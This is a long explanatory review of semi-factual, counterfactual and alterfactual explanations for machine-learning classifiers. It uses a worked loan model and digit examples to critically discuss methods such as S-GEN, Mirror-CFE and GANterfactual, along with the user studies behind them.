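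Confusability is the most relevant measure for borderline edits. It compares a semi-factual's distance from the core of its own class with its distance from the core of the opposite class, and penalizes edits that could pass for counterfactuals. The 2023 survey instead scored semi-factuals higher the closer they were to the nearest case with the opposite outcome. A request for 25.1 scores well on that older measure but would probably score badly on confusability. The change partly abandons the idea that a semi-factual should be as close to the boundary as possible. The autoencoder's results show the trade-off, because it produced some of the most distant edits but also some of the most confusable.

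### No agreed definition, and few easy cases

These measures differ partly because researchers are looking for different things. Artelt and colleagues review two definitions that computer scientists have used to study how hard it is to compute a semi-factual. Under one, a semi-factual is the largest change that leaves the outcome the same. This definition makes sense only when each feature has a limited set of values. Otherwise, a refused applicant could keep asking for a larger loan without ever reaching a largest change.

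Under the other definition, the explanation is a minimum sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features that guarantees the outcome whatever values the others take. Suppose an applicant with an income of 40 asks for a loan of 70, and nobody in the bank's market earns more than 120. In the loan model, a loan of 70 requires an income above 130, so the size of the loan alone is enough for a refusal. The explanation would be "whatever you earned, the bank would refuse a loan of 70". This covers every possible income, so it does not depend on a single edited application near the boundary. It works less well for the applicant who asked for 30. An income of 60 would get that loan approved, and a loan of 15 would be approved at the current income, so the only sufficient reason is both features together, which is the whole application.

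For linear models such as the loan model, an algorithm can solve both problems in a time that grows manageably with the number of features. For a common type of neural network, finding the largest change is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every input, and researchers doubt that one exists. Finding a minimum sufficient reason for such a network is probably harder still. Finding one can become just as hard for a linear model if the result must also be plausible, as judged by a neural network.

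These are worst-case results, mostly for features with a few fixed values, and a heuristic may still find a useful semi-factual quickly. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting explanations with reasonable properties instead of requiring the best one. They also prove that even approximating the best counterfactual is hard for several kinds of model, but say that semi-factuals still need a similar analysis. "Even if you had asked for 26" may therefore describe only the largest change the program happened to find, and the actual limit may be much further away.

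### "Even if" for people who got what they wanted

Most semi-factual explanations describe refusals, but Kenny and Huang (2023) apply them to approvals in *The Utility of “Even if…” Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*. An applicant approved for a loan might want to know that the bank would still approve it with half the down-payment. A patient might want to know that half the dose of a drug would keep the risk of disease just as low. Kenny and Huang point out that banks have little reason to tell applicants this, since a larger down-payment reduces the bank's risk.

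A large change is not always a benefit, so they replace distance with gain, which measures how much better off the person would be. Someone who wants more time with their family gains from working fewer hours and loses from working more, even if both changes are the same size. Gain also includes the consequences of an action. If a person earns less, for example, their ratio of debt to income rises too. Kenny and Huang's method, S-GEN, looks for a set of m suggestions that maximizes

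(1/m) × Σ(plausibility × gain) + γ × diversity,

where diversity is the average distance between the suggestions and γ sets how much it matters. Multiplying plausibility by gain prevents an unrealistic suggestion from winning on gain alone. With a gain of 10 and a plausibility of 0.1, a suggestion scores 1, while one with a gain of 4 and a plausibility of 0.9 scores 3.6. If the method added the two numbers, the unrealistic suggestion would win by 10.1 to 4.9.

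S-GEN also requires a margin of safety, meaning that every application within a set distance of the suggested one must succeed too. For an applicant with an income of 40 and an approved loan of 15, the largest "even if" loan without a margin is just under 25, with a probability of approval barely above 0.5. If the application must stay at least 2 units from the boundary in straight-line distance, the largest loan falls to about 22.7 and the probability rises to 0.61. The applicant gives up about $2,300 of possible borrowing for an explanation that is more likely to remain true.

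Kenny and Huang adapted three existing methods to the task and compared S-GEN with them on three datasets. S-GEN did best on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity. In a second test, which took consequences into account, 87% of its suggestions passed a robustness check, compared with 54% and 7% for two other methods. S-GEN was not among the best three methods in the 2024 comparison by Aryal and Keane, but that comparison gives higher scores for distance of any kind, including changes that would leave the applicant worse off.

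Kenny and Huang recruited 15 people online and showed them three loan approvals and three refusals, each with a counterfactual and a semi-factual. The participants rated the usefulness of both explanations from 1 to 5. They rated the semi-factuals as significantly more useful for approvals. For refusals, they rated the counterfactuals as more useful, according to Aryal and Keane's 2026 account of the study.

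This result is plausible, but the comparison itself may partly explain it. After an approval, a counterfactual shows people how they could have lost the loan (in one of Kenny and Huang's illustrations, by working 12 hours less per week), while a semi-factual shows them what else they could get. With fifteen participants, the study could detect only a large difference, and the researchers let participants decide what "useful" meant. The ratings do not show whether anyone understood the model better. Aryal and Keane wrote in 2024 that the few existing user studies of semi-factuals, including this one, had design flaws, but they did not list the flaws.

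The two kinds of explanation may be most useful together. In another of Kenny and Huang's illustrations, the bank would still approve the loan if the applicant doubled the repayment term and worked 8 fewer hours per week. An applicant who also knows that the bank would refuse the loan if they worked 12 fewer hours can tell roughly how far they can cut their hours, although the longer repayment term makes the comparison inexact.

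### Naming what keeps the decision in place

From a semi-factual about the size of a loan, a refused applicant can learn that something else is responsible, but not what it is. In their 2026 paper, Aryal and Keane try to supply the missing reason. They imagine Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and a loan of $20,000. The usual explanation is that he could have borrowed $65,000. Aryal and Keane add that he could have done so because his credit score is good enough. The bank would refuse him at $70,000.

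They call credit score the hidden feature in this example, and expect its influence to rise as the influence of the loan amount falls. They collected about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from eight existing methods and found this pattern in 89% of them. Their own method searches for this pattern in three steps.

1. It treats one feature as the key feature and uses an evolutionary search to change it as much as possible, while keeping the decision, the plausibility of the input and the other features roughly as they were.
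2. It creates ten inputs between the original and the edit. At each one, it uses SHAP, a common method for dividing a model's output among its features, to estimate each feature's separate contribution.
3. It keeps the edit in which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently, and names the other feature whose contribution rises most consistently.

The method repeats this for every feature and reports the best result. It found the seesaw pattern for almost all inputs in four of five datasets. On all five datasets, its edits also changed fewer features than the best edits from the existing methods and were less likely to be mistaken for the opposite class.

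However, the named feature is not necessarily the most important one. The method measures how consistently a feature's contribution rises, not how much, so it can pick a feature with a tiny but steady rise over one with a large, uneven rise. A feature can also keep a decision in place without its contribution rising at all. In the loan model, an income of 40 adds 4 to the score whether the applicant asks for 30 or 26. Income is part of the reason for both refusals, but its contribution doesn't change.

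Aryal and Keane ran two small studies, each with 15 people and 32 loan scenarios, half of them approvals and half refusals. Participants chose which of two explanations would be more useful to the customer.

| Choice | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-factual with the hidden feature, over the same one without it | 69% | 80% |
| Semi-factual that the method rated as good, over one it rated as bad | 69% | 81% |

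The preferences were clear in both studies and statistically significant in the first, but the significance tests appear to treat all 240 choices for each outcome as independent, although each person made 16 of them. People may also prefer any explanation that includes a reason, even a wrong one. A comparison with a false or irrelevant hidden feature would have tested this.

In the second study, neither explanation mentioned a hidden feature. Aryal and Keane suggest that participants may still have sensed that another factor was involved. A simpler interpretation is that participants preferred larger changes, because the good explanations also changed the key feature more. A larger change may simply be a better offer for an approved customer, but for a refused one it is stronger evidence that the loan's size was not the main problem. The study therefore still supports the idea that distance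 makes a semi-factual more useful.

### Persuasion, resignation and the missing limit

The early case-based methods aimed to find convincing examples, but a convincing explanation can support a wrong decision. Suppose a network misreads a 4 as a 9. A semi-factual might show that it would still output 9 if the top of the digit were even more open. This is true, and it may increase a viewer's trust in the network even though the answer is wrong. In their survey, Aryal and Keane warn that semi-factuals can both convince and dissuade people, and they ask developers to check that each one is robust before showing it to anyone. That check would catch fragile explanations but not this one, because a network can make the same mistake consistently.

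The emotional effects can also be good or bad. Kenny and Keane suggest that semi-factuals could soften bad news, such as a refused loan or a serious diagnosis. Kenny and Huang worry that these explanations make a refused applicant's situation seem hopeless. Both are probably right, depending on what the person can still do. Less regret helps someone who has no better option, but it could stop another applicant from making a small change that would succeed. Aryal and Keane cite work by the psychologist David Green, who found that semi-factuals help persuade people not to take further action.

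An applicant cannot tell from the wording of a semi-factual how close they are to approval. Suppose a bank refuses two applicants who each have an income of $40,000. The first asked for $30,000 and learns that the bank would have refused even $26,000. The second asked for $70,000 and learns that it would have refused even $60,000. After these edits, the first applicant has an approval probability of 0.45 and needs to cut the request by just over another $1,000. The second has a probability of 0.001 and needs to cut it by another $35,000. Both receive the same kind of sentence, and the second applicant's describes a larger change, even though the first is far closer to approval.

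Adding the limit solves this in the loan model. "At your income, the bank refuses any request of 25 or more" covers every semi-factual about a smaller loan and also shows the applicant what would work. This is harder with many features, because the limit on one depends on all the others, and harder still with a picture, where no single quantity measures how open a loop is. The hidden feature in Aryal and Keane's explanations instead gives a reason for the refusal, as in "Even if you had asked for 26, because your income is too low", but the first applicant still cannot tell that she is only about $1,000 from approval.

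## The case for showing the transition and the uncertainty

A digit with a half-open loop is much less confusing as the middle picture in a series from a clear 9 to a clear 4, with the network's probability under each picture, than when it is presented simply as a 4. Some researchers therefore want explanations to include borderline inputs and label them as borderline. Developers can also use these inputs to find where a model's confidence is low, and similar methods can explain a low probability instead of a decision.

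### From a single edit to a series

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains a generator to make such a series. The generator produces plausible variations of a picture that gradually move the classifier's probability from the original class to its negation, such as from "smiling" to "not smiling". It takes a picture and a desired probability, so a designer can ask for steps at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.

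*DISSECT* (2021) describes how the training works. It rewards realistic pictures, and it penalizes the generator for changing a picture when the desired probability is the one the picture already has. It also penalizes any difference between the desired probability α and the probability p that the classifier gives the generated picture. For two classes, this last penalty is

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

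If α is 0.7, the penalty is zero at p = 0.7, 0.08 at p = 0.5 and 0.15 at p = 0.9. A picture meant for the middle of the series should therefore be one the classifier is unsure about.

*DISSECT* also points out that the method finds only one path to the other class. A refused loan applicant could get approval by asking for less or by earning more, but a single series would show only one of these or a mixture of both. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) instead shows several pictures, some that stay in the original class and others that "morph" into another.

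A series can also explain decisions about tabular data and text. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) first finds a counterfactual with few changes, then makes the changes one at a time, starting with the one that alters the model's score least. For the applicant whose score rose from −2.0 to 0.1 when she asked for a smaller loan and added a guarantor, the guarantor comes first because it adds only 0.9. She would see probabilities of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.52. This shows her that a guarantor alone is not enough, but she could still believe that the smaller loan alone would be.

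### Reflecting an input in the boundary

In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, the generator learns a path between the classes. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the path from the classifier's own boundary. Its method, Mirror-CFE, uses the features in the network's last layer, where the score for each class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. To compare a 9 with a 4, it subtracts the weights for 9 from the weights for 4 to get a vector w, and subtracts the constants in the same order to get b. The network scores 4 higher than 9 when w·z + b is positive, where z is the list of features. The boundary between the two classes is therefore flat in this space, like a mirror, even if it is very irregular in pixel space.

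The method moves the features straight towards the mirror and out the other side:

z(k) = z − 2k × (w·z + b)/‖w‖² × w.

At k = 0 the features are those of the original. At k = 0.5 they are at its projection, the nearest point on the boundary, and at k = 1 they are at its reflection, as far behind the boundary as the original is in front. Points before the projection are semi-factuals and points after it are counterfactuals. (The formula printed in the paper divides by ‖w‖ only once, which gives the same path only if ‖w‖ is 1.)

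The same calculation works for the loan model and the applicant with an income of 40 who asked for 30.

| k | Income | Loan | Probability of approval | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 0.27 | none (the original) |
| 0.25 | 41 | 28 | 0.38 | semi-factual |
| 0.5 | 42 | 26 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| 0.75 | 43 | 24 | 0.62 | counterfactual |
| 1 | 44 | 22 | 0.73 | counterfactual |

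The reflection swaps the probabilities of the two classes, so the series ends only as far inside the target class as it began inside the original one. An applicant who asked for 25.2 starts with an approval probability of 0.49 and ends at 0.51. If the network classifies the original picture with low confidence, it also classifies the last picture in the series with low confidence. Chowdhury and colleagues don't go past k = 1, to keep the edit small.

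Equal steps in k do not give equal steps in probability either. If the original has a score of −5, the probability of the target class starts below 0.01, rises from 0.27 to 0.73 between k = 0.4 and k = 0.6, and changes much more slowly on the rest of the path. A designer who wants readers to see the transition should choose the values of k from the probabilities, which the method allows.

When there are more than two classes, Mirror-CFE swaps the raw scores of the original and target classes, leaves the other scores unchanged, and searches for features that produce this new set of scores. At the midpoint, the original and target classes have about the same probability, but both are below 0.5.

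### Turning the path into pictures

A generator has to turn each point on the path into a picture. Chowdhury and colleagues train it so that the fixed classifier gives each picture roughly the intended probabilities. When they also used an ordinary penalty for distance from the original, the generator learned to change the predicted class with invisible noise.

The researchers replaced this penalty with one that compares distances. If a point's features are twice as far from a real 4 as from the original 9, its picture should also be twice as far from that 4 as from the 9, with a tolerance of 20%. The benefit was modest. On pictures of clothing, 95% of the reflections reached the target class with the new penalty and 97% without it. After they blurred the pictures to remove fine noise, 96% reached it with the new penalty and 92% without.

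Across digits, clothing and blood cells, at least 99% of the first counterfactuals after the boundary were valid, and the classifier's confidence was on average within three percentage points of the intended value. About 99% also kept their new class after blurring. But Chowdhury and colleagues call the first counterfactuals adversarial in two of their three clothing examples and in their blood cell example, so passing the blur test evidently does not guarantee that a person can see a meaningful change.

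The changes became visible closer to k = 1, but the pictures did not become more realistic. Chowdhury and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; a lower FID means more realistic pictures. From the first counterfactual to the reflection, FID stayed at about 3.2 for digits but rose from 2.8 to 4.4 for clothing and from 86 to 133 for blood cells.

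A series is particularly helpful when the classifier has made a mistake. In one example, the network misclassified a 4 as a 9, and the series ran from 9 to 4. Near k = 0.8, the top of the digit bent upwards and the probability of a 4 rose sharply. In another, the network misclassified a checked coat as a shirt, and the series gradually removed the checks. Many shirts in the dataset have checks, so the checks may have caused the mistake. A developer could test this on other coats.

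Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that changes early in the series are critical and later ones merely "good to have". This is less certain, because the order of the changes comes partly from a separate technique, class activation mapping, and not only from the path across the boundary. To keep larger pictures sharp, their generator copies detail from the original and allows changes only in part of the picture. That part grows with k, starting with the regions that class activation mapping marks as most important.

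### Making ambiguous inputs on purpose

To test a model, a developer may want only the middle of the series. Near-bound counterfactuals are edited inputs for which the original and target classes have almost equal probabilities and the other classes have almost none. If p₀ is the probability of the original class, p₁ that of the target and s the sum of the others, a search can find them by minimizing

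15(p₁ − p₀)² + 20s²

together with penalties for distance from the original and for poor reconstruction.

The second term penalises images that could be almost any digit. Probabilities of 0.35 for 9, 0.35 for 4 and 0.30 for the other digits give a loss of 1.8, even though the gap between 9 and 4 is zero. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 give a loss of 0.15. Subtracting 5(p₁ − p₀) from the loss makes the search favour the target class, and the loss is then lowest at 0.58 for the target and 0.42 for the original. Adding the term instead reverses these two probabilities and produces a semi-factual.

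Developers can ask people to label these inputs and then retrain the model on them. This works best when people can confidently label inputs on which the model has low confidence. If people also disagree about a digit, training on a single label would push the model toward a confidence that their answers don't support.

In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) generated new borderline pictures instead of editing existing ones. They trained small networks to separate five pairs of similar classes, such as 7 and 1 or sneakers and sandals, with three networks for each pair. For each network, they trained a generator to produce realistic pictures that the network classified with low confidence. They made 15,000 pictures and kept only those closest to the boundary. They grouped these by their features in the network, chose the most central picture in each group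 and calculated how much each of its pixels contributed to the output.

In the example shown, the chosen pictures for 7 and 1 all lacked part of the upper section of the 7. The pixel contributions suggested that the network relies on the top corner and the middle line to recognize a 7. A developer learns more from this pattern than from a single ambiguous digit, because it describes a kind of input that may be hard for the network to classify. But the evidence comes from generated pictures and from the pair of digits with the clearest groups. Erasing the same section from real 7s would be a better test.

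The generator was also inefficient, since on average only 14% of its pictures were close enough to the boundary. The FID of these selected pictures was 250 points higher than that of the full set. Part of this difference may come from the measure itself, because FID tends to be higher for smaller sets. FID also compares the pictures with ordinary digits, so even perfectly realistic drawings of ambiguous digits would probably score badly.

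### Explaining the confidence instead of the decision

A person who sees a low probability may want to know what caused it. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest edit that moves the model's confidence past a chosen value without changing the decision. They call these edits counterfactuals because the confidence changes, but the edits are semi-factuals by the usual definition.

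Confidence here is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The loan model refuses the request for 30 with a probability of 0.73, so its confidence is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If the applicant had asked for 27, the bank would still have refused, but the confidence would have been only 0.20. The applicant can see from this drop that a smaller request brings approval closer, which an ordinary "even if" explanation leaves out.

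Le and colleagues tested such explanations on 180 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half saw predictions about people's incomes and half about whether employees would leave their jobs. In each half, 30 people got no explanation, 30 got a table of edited examples with the confidence for each, and 30 got a graph of how the confidence changed with one feature. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "not enough information" scored zero.

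Both kinds of explanation significantly improved scores and trust in both halves of the study. People's understanding of the model did not differ significantly between the tables and the graphs. People trusted the graphs more and were more satisfied with them, but only for the income predictions.

The study shows that people can use these explanations to predict a model's confidence, but not that they need the counterfactual form to do so, because the comparison group saw no confidence figures. The scoring also made the task harder for that group. Guessing among three options loses one point per question on average, so someone without information does best by declining to answer. The increase in trust is also hard to evaluate, because the study did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones.

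People's written reasons show how they misread the explanations. Five wrong answers about the income predictions came from people who saw a table and confused two occupations with confidences of 93% and 91%. Others treated the examples as past cases. In one question, the model's confidence that employees would leave rose as their daily pay fell. One participant, choosing between pay of 200, 201 and 247, picked 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the example. Graphs prevented this mistake, but some people who saw them refused to extend a trend beyond the values on the graph.

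### Showing what would make the model sure

In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) edit a picture until the classifier becomes confident, then use the difference between the two versions to explain why it was unsure about the original. They measure confidence by multiplying the highest class probability by the estimated probability that the picture resembles the training data.

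They tested five ways of making the edits on pictures of simulated lunar terrain and German speed limit signs. Each set contained 600 low-scoring pictures, 100 for each of six known causes: unfamiliar content, noise, pixelation, and unusual brightness, contrast or saturation. Two methods changed the pixels directly and kept the picture close to the original, but their changes were often invisible or looked artificial, and generally left the real cause in place. The other three used an autoencoder and often corrected the cause, for example by removing noise or reducing brightness.

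Pohland and Tomlin asked a language model, rather than people, to name the cause. It was right about 19% of the time when it saw only the original picture, and 29% to 37% when it also saw an edited one. Most of the improvement came from noisy pictures, while for pixelated ones the edited picture made the answers worse. After they trained the model on examples of correct explanations, it was right at least 98% of the time without any edited picture. They recommend testing the method on people next.

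An edit that restores the classifier's confidence can also remove the feature that made it uncertain. The classifier was not trained on signs for 20 km/h, and the edits replaced the 2 with a digit from a familiar sign. The edited sign is clear but shows the wrong speed limit. A viewer has to compare it with the original to identify the 2 as the problem, which the language model almost never did.

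### When a model declines to decide

Some systems give no decision when their confidence is too low. Suppose the bank passes an application to a loan officer if the probability of approval is between 0.4 and 0.6. For an income of 40, that covers requests between about 23 and 27. An applicant who asked for 26 could learn that the officer would still have had to decide if she had asked for 23. This edit crosses the old line at 25, below which the model favours approval, but the outcome is the same.

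Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, developed explanations of this kind. They search for an input that the system would still decline with at least as much certainty as the original. The search favors large changes to few features and avoids features already used in another explanation for the same person. Several explanations together can therefore show which features were not responsible.

Artelt and Hammer tested the method with three classifiers on one wine dataset and three medical ones. To create declined cases, they added noise to a random 30% of the features. At least 89% of the explanations met the requirements in eight of the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, but for one classifier the share fell to 40% and 49% on two medical datasets. The explanations mostly left the noisy features alone, which Artelt and Hammer take as a sign that the method identifies irrelevant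 features. This is weak evidence, because each explanation changed only 4% to 10% of the features and would have missed most of the noisy ones by chance. They did not require plausible inputs, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether people find the explanations useful.

### Length, generated pictures and unreliable probabilities

A series takes longer to read than a single edit, and each extra number gives readers another chance to make the kind of mistake Le and colleagues recorded. *Evaluating Explainable AI* keeps the series short by showing only the last four steps before the decision changes. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives radiologists an animation of the change with a map of where it occurs. A loan applicant probably needs only three rows: the original request, the last refusal and the first approval. The full path is more useful to a developer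 looking for faults.

Dependence on the generator is harder to avoid. Few real pictures lie halfway between two classes, so the generator has little training data for the part of the series that is supposed to be informative. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes its edits using only the classifier, but has not yet tested whether clinicians find them useful. A simple precaution is to run every generated picture through the classifier again and print the resulting probability instead of the intended one. Mirror-CFE's animations display both. This check can identify pictures with the wrong probability, but not pictures whose changes are invisible.

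The probabilities may be badly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often the model is right. If a bank doubled all the numbers in the loan model, the series in the table above would run from 0.12 to 0.88 instead of 0.27 to 0.73, but it would cross the boundary at the same point. The order of the steps and the place where the decision changes are therefore more reliable than the individual probabilities.

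Pohland and Tomlin calibrate their score on real pictures kept out of the training data, so that it matches the classifier's accuracy. This is better than using raw probabilities, but the calibration may not hold for generated pictures, which can differ from real ones in ways the score does not detect. Letting the classifier decline to decide when certainty is low does not solve the problem either. Artelt and Hammer calculate certainty from the classifier's own probabilities, so an unfamiliar input with a high probability can still get a decision.

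A probability of 0.5 also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty produced it, so a designer could print an ensemble's disagreement beside each step. If disagreement rises sharply in the middle of the series, the viewer should treat those pictures as unlike the training data, even if they look like natural mixtures of a 9 and a 4.

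## What studies of people have found

Critics of borderline edits assume that people find them harder to understand than edits that end well inside the target class. Few researchers have tested this assumption, partly because they rarely test counterfactual methods on people. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactuals, of which 36 reported some user evaluation and only 7% compared rival algorithms. Röber and colleagues mistakenly give 7% as the share of papers with any user evaluation, which is an easy misreading of the abstract of Delaney and colleagues' paper.

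### Asking people to make the edit

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactual edits, then compared these with edits made by algorithms. They trained a network on handwritten digits and picked 50 of the 107 test digits that it misclassified. Forty-two computer science students edited all 50 with a simple drawing tool. For each digit, the researchers told the students the network's wrong label and the correct one, and asked them to help the program label the picture correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. Another five students edited 30 doodles of everyday things, such as bicycles and pizzas, that a second network had misclassified.

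People and four algorithms edited the same pictures of digits. People changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, the Contrastive Explanations Method and prototype-guided search did, in both Manhattan and straight-line distance. The fourth algorithm, Revise, made larger edits than people did in Manhattan distance and edits of about the same size in straight-line distance. The students who tried to change as little as possible made significantly smaller edits than the other students, but they still changed more than the first three algorithms did.

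The next table shows the average probability of the target class under Monte Carlo dropout and the substitutability of the edited pictures, which is how useful they are as training data.

| Who made the edits | Target probability, digits | Target probability, doodles | Substitutability, digits | Substitutability, doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 43% | 41% |
| Contrastive Explanations Method | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43% | 41% |
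| Prototype-guided search | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49% | 46% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% | 49% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50% | 56% |

The digits people edited ended well inside the target class, with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms. The size of the edits alone does not explain this difference, because the Revise algorithm made the largest changes in total brightness but reached the lowest probability.

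Delaney and colleagues conclude that people's edits are much more representative of the target class. For the digits, the other measures in their table support this only weakly. People beat prototype-guided search by less than one percentage point on substitutability, and their IM1 score was barely better than the best algorithm's (0.98 against 1.00). Revise did best with both digits and doodles on a measure of how isolated a picture is from the training data. People clearly led on similarity to prototypes of the target class, but that measure, like the dropout probability, depends on the network's response to the pictures.

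The doodles show most clearly what the students were trying to do. The network had misclassified one doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while three of the algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels and Revise found no edit. The students also completed a pizza that was unfinished because the people who drew the original doodles had only 20 seconds for each. In general, the students added ink more often than they erased it, which fits an older psychological finding that people tend to imagine adding something to a situation rather than removing something.

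### Repairing a picture and reading an explanation

The students in Delaney and colleagues' study never chose between explanations, and the study didn't test what they understood about the network. It therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that people "prefer" explanations based on prototypes to ones near the decision boundary. Someone who draws a complete 4 when asked for one might still learn a lot from a half-open 9.

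The task also encouraged students to repair the picture. A student who wants to help a program recognize a messy 5 has good reason to draw a tidy 5, even if a smaller change would be enough. Because the target class was always the correct one, the students had no reason to leave evidence for the wrong class in the picture. The standard example of a borderline edit instead changes a correctly classified 9 into a 4.

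Even the students who wanted to make minimal edits could not have matched the algorithms, so the difference in distance is partly due to the tools. An algorithm can check the network's output after every step and stop when the decision changes. The students could draw, erase and start again, but the tool as described did not display the network's output, so they had to guess when they had done enough. An algorithm can also brighten hundreds of pixels imperceptibly, which nobody can do with a pen and an eraser.

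The comparison averaged the students' edits of each picture into one. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the averaged picture can't be farther from the original than the individual edits are on average. Students therefore changed the digits, on average, at least as much as the results suggest. The probability of 0.94 is for an average of 42 drawings, and averaging may have removed odd strokes that would have made the network less confident.

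The students came from one subject at one university, and five people are too few to establish much about doodles. But the experiment shows quite well that people who correct a misread digit do not naturally stop near the network's decision boundary. This is a reason to doubt that small distances make an explanation humanlike, but it leaves open whether people can understand someone else's borderline edit.

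### Comparing finished explanations

A more direct approach is to show people explanations from different methods. According to Delaney and colleagues' review, Förster and colleagues asked people to rate how typical, realistic and suitable counterfactuals were. Counterfactuals from their own optimization method scored higher on all three than those from the gradient-based method of Wachter and colleagues. This supports the demand for realistic edits, but people can rate an explanation as realistic without understanding the model. The study also compared complete methods, which can differ in much more than how close to the boundary their edits end.

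Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones. The method for generating the plausible ones also accounted for how densely the training data surround an edit. According to the paper's subtitle, people learned better from the closest counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues, however, describe the same study as finding no evidence that people could tell the two kinds apart. Both could be true, since people may learn more from one kind without noticing a difference.

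If the result holds up, it is evidence against the idea that plausible edits are always easier to learn from. It may not apply to pictures, though. The subtitle describes the setting as abstract, and people who don't know what a typical member of a class looks like may gain little from seeing one, whereas everyone in the digit studies already knew what a 4 looks like. Comparing close edits with plausible ones is also not the same as varying confidence, because a plausible edit can still end near the boundary.

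In a much larger experiment, which Delaney and colleagues also review, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) had 1,150 people draw common objects, such as an avocado, for a classifier to identify. Some people saw other drawings of the same kind of object, while others saw similar drawings from different classes, such as pears or potatoes. Everyone rated how well they understood the system and how capable it was. The explanations affected the ratings only when the classifier misidentified the drawing, and then only examples from the same class improved them.

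The researchers suggested that examples from other classes were too surprising. Delaney and colleagues add that people could see examples from three different classes at once, which may have been confusing. The examples were real drawings by other people, so the experiment compared classes of example rather than stopping points for an edit. Its results are compatible with people finding typical examples helpful, but the experiment didn't test whether a half-finished edit would have done worse.

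Two other image studies in the review are too small to be conclusive. Goyal and colleagues marked the regions of bird photographs that distinguish one species from another, and tested 26 people. Those who saw the counterfactual regions were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 74.3% for people who saw regions without a counterfactual and 71.1% for people who saw no explanation. Neither difference was statistically significant. In one part of their study, Akula and colleagues compared their method with nine others by dividing 20 experts among ten groups, so the result for their method came from only two people, who each judged five pictures.

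Outside image classification, studies have had mixed results on whether counterfactuals help people. Warren and colleagues found that they improved people's understanding of a simulated app that judged whether someone was fit to drive after drinking. Van der Waa and colleagues found no such benefit with a simulated app that gave advice on insulin, and people followed its advice even when it was wrong. Lage and colleagues found that people took longer over tasks involving counterfactuals, rated them as harder and made more mistakes. If any counterfactual takes extra effort to read, people's trouble with a borderline edit may have little to do with the boundary.

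### X-rays edited to full confidence

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested edits made to push the predicted probability as far from the decision boundary as possible. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then trained a generator to make X-rays of healthy lungs look diseased and the reverse. The generator's loss included the squared difference between the classifier's output for the target class and a probability of 1. They chose this target because they wanted expressive images that non-experts could understand. They mention that a target of 0.51 would keep the images closer to the boundary.

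About 95% of the edited X-rays changed the network's decision. When the generator was trained without the loss term for the network's output, only 38% did. This check on the generator is useful because an edited X-ray can pass the discriminator as a diseased lung without changing the decision of the network being explained.

The researchers recruited 122 people online and divided them into three groups. One group saw the edited X-rays. The other two saw the original with highlights from LIME or LRP, two common methods for marking the parts of a picture that influenced a decision. Participants predicted how the network would classify X-rays and described what they thought it based its decisions on. They also answered questions about their trust, satisfaction, feelings and confidence in detecting pneumonia with such explanations.

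The edited X-rays did significantly better than both kinds of highlighting on measures of understanding, satisfaction, trust, emotions and confidence. The choice of disease helps explain this. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look cloudy, and a highlight can show which areas influenced the network without showing that the cloudiness was what mattered.

The experiment suggests that people without medical training can learn from edits with a high target probability. But all the edits had the same target, so we can't tell whether the high confidence helped. Edits with a target of 0.51 might have been too faint to notice, or they might have made the network's threshold clearer. The experiment could have tested this directly by adding a group that saw those edits.

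### Changing what the model ignores

Alterfactuals are edits that change only features the model ignores. They can show that a feature doesn't affect a decision, which a counterfactual leaves open. For example, a bank whose model ignores gender could tell a refused applicant that the decision would have been the same whatever her gender.

*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) defines an alterfactual as the edit furthest from the original that keeps the same decision and the same distance to the decision boundary. A confident decision therefore stays confident, and the edit does not need to mix evidence for two classes.

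An edit can keep the same distance, however, and still change features that matter to the model. In the loan model, an applicant with an income of 40 who asks for 30 and an applicant with an income of 60 who asks for 40 both have a score of −1, because the effects of the two changes cancel out. An edit that turns the first applicant into the second meets the formal definition, even though income and loan size are the only features that matter to this model. A designer also has to check that each changed feature has no effect by itself or in combination with others.

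The first experiment used an imaginary system that decides whether historical documents are forgeries. Under its hidden rules, a document with 50 words or fewer was a forgery, one with 51 to 150 words was a forgery unless its parchment was dark, and anything longer was authentic. The year on the document had no effect. In the example participants saw, the original had 40 words and dark parchment. The counterfactual raised the word count to 51, just past the threshold, while the alterfactual changed the parchment to light and the year from 150 BC to AD 200.

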